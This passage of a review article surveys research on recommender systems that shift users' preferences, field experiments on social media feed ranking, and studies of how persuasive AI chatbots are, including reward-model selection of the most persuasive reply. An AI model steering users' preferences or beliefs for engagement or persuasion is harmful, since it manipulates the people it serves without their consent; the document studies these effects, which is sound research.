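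Researchers built a small game to see when a learner would act to improve its later scores. The learner plays repeatedly against its own previous move. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Constant defection therefore averages −½ a round, and constant cooperation averages 0. A learner that optimises only the current round's score should defect, and under ordinary training it did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation often became common, especially in large populations, although each learner still optimised only the current round's score. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better in later rounds, so the outer loop copied them.

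The outer loop had a similar effect on a simulated news recommender. Accuracy rose sooner, and users' interests shifted faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Krueger and colleagues had built drift into this environment, so selection increased the drift rather than creating it, and did so only among learners with an accuracy above 60%.

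Companies select in much the same way when they run A/B tests and keep the winner. If one version of a feed always shows A and another always shows B, the first wins a five-round test and the second wins a 20-round test. Neither version plans ahead, but the length of the test acts as a planning horizon. This selection pressure is probably weaker than in the simulation, because a company compares fewer versions and its results are noisy. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

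A recommender model can be stable and accurate even if it has changed what its users want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) connects recommender feedback loops to research on predictors that change what they predict. Such a predictor can settle into being the best model for the population it has produced. Retraining then stops changing the model, and engineers may conclude that it has learned what people like.

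### Would a shorter horizon help?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues find that shortening the horizon, to weaken the incentive that long horizons can create, reduces some kinds of influence and worsens others. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for the later gains from recommending something like item B. But it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets more clicks today but erodes trust in the feed, so a system that optimises only one step ahead always chooses it, while a longer horizon may prevent this. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

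*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that filters out all harmful material, which remains available elsewhere. Even with this filtering, the recommender can still do harm by shifting users' interests in ways that make them more likely to find that material on their own.

There is little public evidence on whether optimising over longer horizons shifts users' preferences in deployed systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines a live video recommender that its engineers trained with reinforcement learning. One change nearly tripled how often the system nominated videos from outside the historically top ranks, and another raised watch time by 0.85%. But the engineers published no comparison with a version that ignored future rewards, so it is impossible to tell whether looking ahead contributed to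 these results. They also did not measure whether users' preferences changed.

In each of the simulations, researchers decided how users would change. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) explains that simulations can explore long-term effects but rest on assumptions that may not hold outside them, while experiments on platforms involve real people but usually last only a short time.

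One questionable assumption is that users just keep clicking. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who always clicks ends up with a weighted average of two opinions:

long-run opinion = η × initial opinion + (1 − η) × recommended opinion

Someone who is firmly against a bill (−1) but keeps seeing articles in favour of it (+1) ends up mildly in favour (0.2) if η is 0.4. Users who pull back enough return to their original opinion, but only by giving up the platform. Users who pull back less can keep using it and still limit how far they drift. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) identifies conditions under which such users are better off holding back, even though they see less content. To resist in this way, people have to notice that they are drifting, which is hard to do while scrolling with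 divided attention.

The incentive to change what people want is therefore well established, and so is the possibility that preferences drift even when the system does not plan ahead. Field experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is in real people.

### Safe shifts

A company could also try to predict preference shifts before launching a new recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on past logs to infer users' preferences and how they change. The company would then simulate its users under the new recommender and compare the resulting shifts with a set of "safe shifts".

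Safe shifts form what engineers call a trust region, an area within which they are willing to assume that behaviour is acceptable. The method doesn't need a definition of a good shift. It treats a shift as more suspect the further it goes from the ones on the list, even though some shifts outside the list will be harmless. Carroll and colleagues put two on it. One is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if the recommender chose items at random, which they use as a stand-in for how preferences would develop naturally. They then train the recommender on the sum of three quantities:

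engagement under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under "natural" preferences

An item therefore scores well only if the user would also have liked it at the start and after seeing only random content. The table gives average totals for simulated users over a session. All three recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
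|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users' preferences into one region of preference space, where their choices were less random. Judged by those users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The one-step recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight. A company that depends on advertising might disagree, although engagement was only about 8% lower than with the one-step recommender.

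In practice, a company would have to rely on a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues used such a model for both training and scoring, the unpenalised recommender scored a total of 7.17 across the three measures, against a true total of 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised version higher, but it greatly overestimated the system it was meant to flag. A company couldn't check for this error with real users, because their true preferences can't be looked up. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that the method needs a realistic account of how people choose.

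### Whose preferences should count

Penalising every shift in people's preferences from a baseline also penalises changes they welcome. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. To serve her preferences, the assistant must first decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her new one.

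The paper goes through eight possible answers, using a different Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further one at +100. If each step counts according to Bob's preferences at that step, converting him breaks even after two steps and has a positive total from the third. A recommender that maximises clicks over time comes close to following this rule. If only his final preferences count, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step. Chatbot training usually works in a similar way, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

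A system that goes by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, it will pull him back whenever he begins to doubt. The same rule fails Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life, because the system would make him a poet and keep him from giving it up.

Another possible standard is the preferences people would have had without the system, which is close to the "natural" shifts above. But a system would get no credit for improving on those preferences, and some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are useful because they change people. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this test. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*,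 object that inaction always passes, so the rule would probably recommend it much of the time.

None of the eight answers works in every case, and more mathematics may not help. The same numbers could describe a feed that draws someone into conspiracy theories or a piano teacher whose reluctant pupil grows up to love playing, yet most people would approve only of the teacher. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without first settling the theory.

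### Preferences about preferences

Whether a preference shift is welcome may depend on whether the person wants to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender has to find this out. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone with a guilty pleasure likes a programme but wishes they didn't. Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually changed that person's taste would cause a welcome shift. Click data can't distinguish it from an unwelcome one, and measuring shifts against a baseline of random recommendations would penalise both. People also care how they change, and may be happy to be persuaded by learning more about something but not by a system influencing them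 without permission.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it. With items A and B, the recommender would ask whether the user wanted to become a keen viewer of B and drop B if not, regardless of the reward it might bring over 20 rounds. This kind of consent depends on good predictions of preference shifts, which so far exist mainly for simulated users.

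Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. A burger bar next door may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But meta-preferences do change, and Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then shift their ordinary preferences with their apparent approval, though they don't know how easy that would be.

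Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do in pursuit of a user's wellbeing. One limit caps the total conflict between short-term wants and longer-term commitments over the whole period of use. Another requires that people, looking back, would not have preferred a readily available alternative. People would judge this using the preferences they ended up with, so Bob the believer's case would probably pass. Catching it would take a further limit on how far a system may change someone's preferences at all, which somebody would have to set. A platform could instead ask people what they want to become before they have spent months in its feed, when it has had less chance to shape the answer. That gives authority back to initial preferences, so the platform would need to keep asking, because people are entitled to change their minds.

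## What field experiments on social media feeds have found

In a field experiment on a feed, researchers randomly assign some users to a changed feed, as in a company's A/B test, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the change. Researchers have measured how long people stay, what they see, how they feel and what they think about politics. They have found large effects on what people see, and much smaller or less certain effects on what they feel and think.

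### From Facebook's emotion experiment to the 2020 election

In 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published the experiment that first made feeds controversial. They had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another, and counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the other group did the opposite. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. Word counts are a rough guide to mood, since people may copy the tone around them. Most of the criticism was that Facebook had not asked these users for their consent.

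The best-known later study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested whether feed ranking changes political attitudes. The researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 US election. They recruited more than 20,000 users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Companion trials that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources did not change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess.

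In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues disputed how far the main result could be generalised. The experiment overlapped with emergency measures that Meta had introduced around the election, which changed its usual ranking to limit misinformation. The chronological feed had shown people more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, and the emergency measures may account for part of that difference. Because assignment was random, the trial is still a fair comparison between chronological order and the ranked feed Meta was running that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about the ranked feed in an ordinary year.

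### Trials without the platform's help

Several research teams have since found ways to run experiments independently. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to X's existing ranked or chronological tab and paid them to stay on it.

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepts the feed before it reaches the screen. A language model checks each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as support for partisan violence, and a post with at least four counts as hostile. The extension then moves these posts down the feed or adds more of them. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

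*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to test five new rankings on three platforms. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Another two replaced political posts, either with ones likely to interest both parties or with ones that defied party stereotypes. The fifth added news from reliable and politically varied outlets. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial in which some of the same researchers hid toxic posts and comments altogether.

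A team led by William Brady built three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create their own. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and a "diversified" one gave less prominence to extreme users and the most prolific posters (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026).

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about each tweet. They did not change anyone's feed.

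| Study | Participants | Length | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 per platform | 3 months, 2020 | Ranked and chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram |
| Milli and colleagues | 806 | Surveys over 2 weeks, 2023 | Tweets from ranked and chronological feeds |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks, 2023 | Ranked and chronological feeds on X |
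| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days, 2024, the last 7 with altered feeds | More or fewer hostile political posts on X |
| Northwestern University | 2,000 | 8 weeks, 2024 | Three custom feeds on Bluesky |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months, 2024–25 | Five new rankings and the usual one on Facebook, X and Reddit |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664 | 6 weeks, in two waves | Feeds with and without toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit |

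### Time spent

People stay longer on a ranked feed than on a chronological one. The Meta trial found this, as did Twitter's own A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite. In the X experiment, 82% of the chronological users who switched to the ranked feed said they were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one used X slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance.

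Changing the rules of a ranked feed has a much smaller effect on time spent. The new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested cut active time by an average of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible for keeping these users on the site. A company may therefore be able to make a feed less divisive without reducing the time people spend on it, at least on desktop computers. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable change in time spent or in how often people liked and reshared posts, but their trial was too small to detect slight decreases.

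There are fewer independent trials of short video. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid people to switch off personalisation for four weeks. Afterwards they used the app less than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a similar two-week trial with 700 TikTok users, which was still under way when the researchers presented it.

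*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a short-video campaign that was meant to get people to go to bed but increased their late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use among people who got this boost rose by 14.75% relative to the control group, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase continued for weeks after the boost ended.

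The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched, and had little data to correct this until the reminders supplied it. Random assignment makes the rise in use credible, but their explanation is less certain because it depends on patterns in the platform's logs. Whatever the cause, a company that stops measuring when a campaign ends may miss much of its effect.

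### What people see

Ranking changes the content of a feed a great deal. Gauthier and colleagues captured the first 100 posts participants would see in X's chronological and ranked feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. The share of posts from political activists was higher in the ranked feed, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%, as was the share from entertainment accounts, at 51.6% compared with 42.4%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher in the ranked feed.

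Feeds ranked by engagement tend to contain more anger than chronological ones. On Twitter in early 2023, Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than chronological ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. On Bluesky, compared with chronological order, the engagement-ranked feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the 2024 election and by nearly 80% after it.

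One result was different on Facebook and Instagram, where the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, as Guess and colleagues report. On Facebook, though, the chronological feed also contained less uncivil language. Ranking therefore doesn't always increase political content. Its effect depends on what the company optimizes for, and in 2020 it probably also depended on the emergency measures.

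Researchers also gather evidence through audits, in which they examine a platform's output from outside, often using automated accounts they control. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) summarises a six-week audit in which X showed both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts mostly posts from their own side. It also describes an analysis of data donated by 347 TikTok users, in which liking videos and following accounts quickly narrowed what users saw.

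It is hard to tell from such findings how much of the narrowing comes from the ranking and how much from the user. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found only mild ideological echo chambers, which they attribute mainly to users' behaviour, though YouTube's recommendations did favour videos similar to the one the user was watching.

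### What people click on and what they say they want

Someone may stop to read an infuriating post, which the system counts as engagement, but still wish the post hadn't been there. To measure this gap, Milli and colleagues showed participants about 20 tweets and asked, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The ranked feed kept people on Twitter longer, and across all topics they said they slightly preferred its tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

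The researchers then built a third feed for each person out of the ten tweets that person had rated highest. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from having fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards the opposing party remained about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided. A variant that broke ties by putting the less hostile tweet first reduced hostility without adding to the one-sidedness. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, neither version is a good guide to what a platform could do with its full stock. Survey answers are also biased, since people may answer as the reader they would like to be.

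Users can also tell a platform what they don't want, but this may have little lasting effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts. They made copies of an account with the same history and tried a different control on each. Marking videos as "Not Interested" worked best of the explicit controls, but the option is hard to find. When the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted topic came back to dominate many of their feeds.

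People don't always enjoy a feed more when it is ranked less for engagement. After the election, Bluesky users with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more than those with the engagement-ranked one. But in the trial by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings slightly lowered an index of user experience, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the drop. The researchers don't know why, but they point out that news can be upsetting and that these feeds replaced posts people may have valued.

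### Feelings

Ranking can change how people feel while they are scrolling. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, participants rated their anger and sadness from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Pushing hostile posts down lowered anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7, while adding hostile posts raised anger by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4. Neither change detectably affected calm or excitement. When the researchers asked again the day after the trial, the groups no longer differed clearly.

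People felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier when reading Twitter's ranked tweets than when reading chronological ones, but also slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected less anger because they assumed that people return to platforms that make them feel good.

Lasting effects on wellbeing are much harder to find. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected any. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks unexpectedly raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, and increased the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so having less to read doesn't seem to be the cause.

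Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for users whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people and fewer from big accounts. The researchers suspect that people missed the company. Users can also learn what a friend is arguing about from the friend's rude posts. The two results do not contradict each other, because Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed without deleting them and asked about momentary anger. The symptom finding comes from only 664 people and needs repeating before anyone designs a feed around it.

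According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported a 0.09 standard deviation improvement in wellbeing, and a similar trial in 2020 found an improvement of about 0.06. But in the Douyin experiment, people who stopped using the app had worse mental health.

### Political attitudes

Many of these studies measure affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

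In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did (margin of error 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Stray and colleagues found that their feed rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees on average, as people felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The effect on the broader polarisation index they had chosen in advance was only 0.027 standard deviations.

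Both teams compare their results with the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States and find that the effects equal roughly two and a half to three years of that rise. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but nobody has shown that a week of less hostile posts reverses three years of polarisation, or that the effect lasts once the hostile posts return.

Simply replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one has not changed affective polarisation on Facebook, Instagram or X. On X, however, switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one did affect opinions on current issues. Gauthier and colleagues looked separately at the roughly 1,200 participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who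 switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively, and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. This shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

Experiments on video recommendations have so far found little political effect. The University of Pennsylvania describes four experiments in which about 9,000 people got recommendations that either matched the politics of the video they had just watched or were evenly balanced. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on polarisation. Opinion polarisation didn't change in the Douyin trial.

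A feed can also change how people see other users without changing their own politics. On Bluesky, users with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the opposing party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. However, they did not post, like or share differently.

### Why null and positive results can both be right

The experiments differed in how much of the feed they changed. Piccardi and colleagues targeted one kind of post, which made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed, and kept the rest. Switching to chronological order changes the whole feed. On Facebook it brought more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and these two changes could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions.

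The experiments also measured different attitudes. Most people have supported a party for years, and a few weeks of altered posts are unlikely to change that. Their views on a recent court case or a foreign leader are less settled. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* gives this as a likely reason why opinions on issues changed on X but partisanship did not.

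The effect of a feed also depends on which feed people start with. In the X experiment, switching the ranked feed on changed opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues trace this partly to the accounts people follow. New users of the ranked feed discovered and followed conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

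This suggests a problem with the Meta trial. Its participants had mostly used ranked feeds for years, so those who moved to chronological order kept a list of friends and pages that the ranking had helped to build. Finding no change after three months does not show that the earlier years of ranking had no effect. This could also explain why quitting Facebook has sometimes affected political views when changing the feed has not, since quitting also cuts people off from those friends and pages.

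The explanation isn't certain. Only 24% of participants had been on the chronological feed at the start, and they had chosen it, so they may not have been typical users. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference, but a trait such as a desire for control could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one. In addition, the evidence on feed content comes from the few hundred participants who ran a browser extension.

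Some null results may simply reflect small effects. Suppose researchers wanted to detect a shift of 0.027 standard deviations by comparing the averages of two equal groups once, at the end. For an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 21,500 people in each group:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.027²

Stray and colleagues could use fewer participants partly because they also had each person's answers from before the trial. But polarisation was one of ten main outcomes they tested, and such a small effect could more easily be due to chance than the large differences in what people see in their feeds.

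### Effects that a trial on individuals cannot see

Trials that compare people within the same society miss the effects that ranked feeds have on everyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that ranked feeds have made everyone 5 points more hostile because politicians and journalists now write for those feeds, and that reading a ranked feed adds 1 more point. Researchers who switch half their participants to a chronological feed will find a difference of only 1 point, since the other 5 points affect both halves.

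Milli and colleagues note that their comparison may understate the effect of ranking. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because ranking rewards them, those tweets also appear in the chronological feed, which narrows the gap between the two feeds. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more than in their trial if a whole platform adopted them, because creators would adapt and less polarised users would share gentler posts. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. They also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

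Average effects may also hide serious harm to a few people. Android Authority reported that TikTok tested new safety features by keeping 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old feed to measure how the features affected use of the app. One of those users was a 16-year-old boy whose feed filled with more than 7,500 videos about depression, loneliness and suicide, and who took his own life in February 2022. A single case cannot show how far the feed contributed to his death, but an average over thousands of volunteers, most of them adults, would be very unlikely to reveal such a risk.

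To measure effects on a whole community, researchers need to compare communities. They could do this with early Facebook because it opened to US colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. A study of that rollout, cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The figure includes the effects students had on one another, since a whole college gained access at once. But it measures the effect of access to Facebook before the site had today's ranked feed. A comparable test of ranking would have to change the feed for entire towns or countries, which only the platforms can do.

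## How well conversational systems persuade, and by what means

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can argue for a view and answer objections as they come up. Most research on how well this works uses online experiments. People state an opinion, chat with a language model instructed to change their minds, and state their opinion again, while a comparison group chats about something unrelated.

This research grew quickly after a 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts do little to change such beliefs. Later trials had similar results. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*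 (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which chatbots lowered conspiracy belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

### Voters, debaters and canvassers

The largest trials are on politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues with almost 77,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with a model that argued for an assigned position. On average, the chat moved their ratings about 9 points towards the model's position.

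A choice between presidential candidates may be harder to shift than an opinion on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, using models that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters less. In Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side moved by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those video adverts usually have. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on concealing the models' purpose.

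*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, which found chatbots and people about equally persuasive on average, with large differences between studies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human opponents. They ran a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and hired professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

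| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual persuader clearly beat the AI. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI still stayed about 4 points ahead.

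These contests took place in text, which suits a language model, and there is less evidence on speech. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a trial in which an AI called about 4,300 Americans to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results varied with the topic and the person.

### From opinions to actions

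In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with nearly 15,000 UK adults, a short chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

How much a setting changed opinions was essentially uncorrelated with how many petition signatures it won. Of eight strategies, telling the model to give information about the issue changed the most minds but won the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by about 16 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability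 to mobilise supporters. Signing a petition takes little effort, and it is unclear whether the result extends to harder actions.

In the study with canvassers, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. The canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although their firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

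### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues compared several possible explanations. The table shows how many points each change added to the average shift in opinion.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
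| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models released by companies, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, and the August 2024 version, which is probably the same size. The difference between the two GPT-4o versions must come largely from OpenAI's post-training.

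A reward model trained on about 56,000 conversations predicted how far each chatbot reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the largest companies would not stop others from building a persuasive chatbot. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice. Training open models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

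**Density of factual claims.** Models persuaded best when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Some strategies from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. That is a correlation, but the contest with debaters provides experimental support. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the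 number of words did.

**Personalisation** has probably caused the most public worry, because of older claims about psychological targeting, in which a campaign fits its messages to each person's personality or background. The best-known evidence is in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the preprint of a trial that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. In the trial, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents were given personal details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of a participant moving towards the opponent's view were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. That increase would raise a 50% probability to about 64%. Without the details, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

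This evidence for personalisation is weaker than it looks, because each version of GPT-4 is compared with human opponents, and with about 150 debates per condition the gap between the two versions is uncertain. The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared personalised and ordinary chats on a much larger scale. They gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further details, such as age and party. No method of personalisation added more than one point. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) also found that models could change people's choices in a game without planning around what each person knew or wanted. A conversation is already personal to some degree, since the model responds to what someone has just written, so a profile may add little. None of these experiments tested a profile built from months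 of someone's private chats, which a chatbot company could use.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. But an AI that had to write like a human persuaded people less than an unrestricted one, even though their conversations had almost exactly the same number of turns, so more turns alone are not enough. A longer dialogue probably helps mostly by leaving room for more claims.

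### More claims, more false claims

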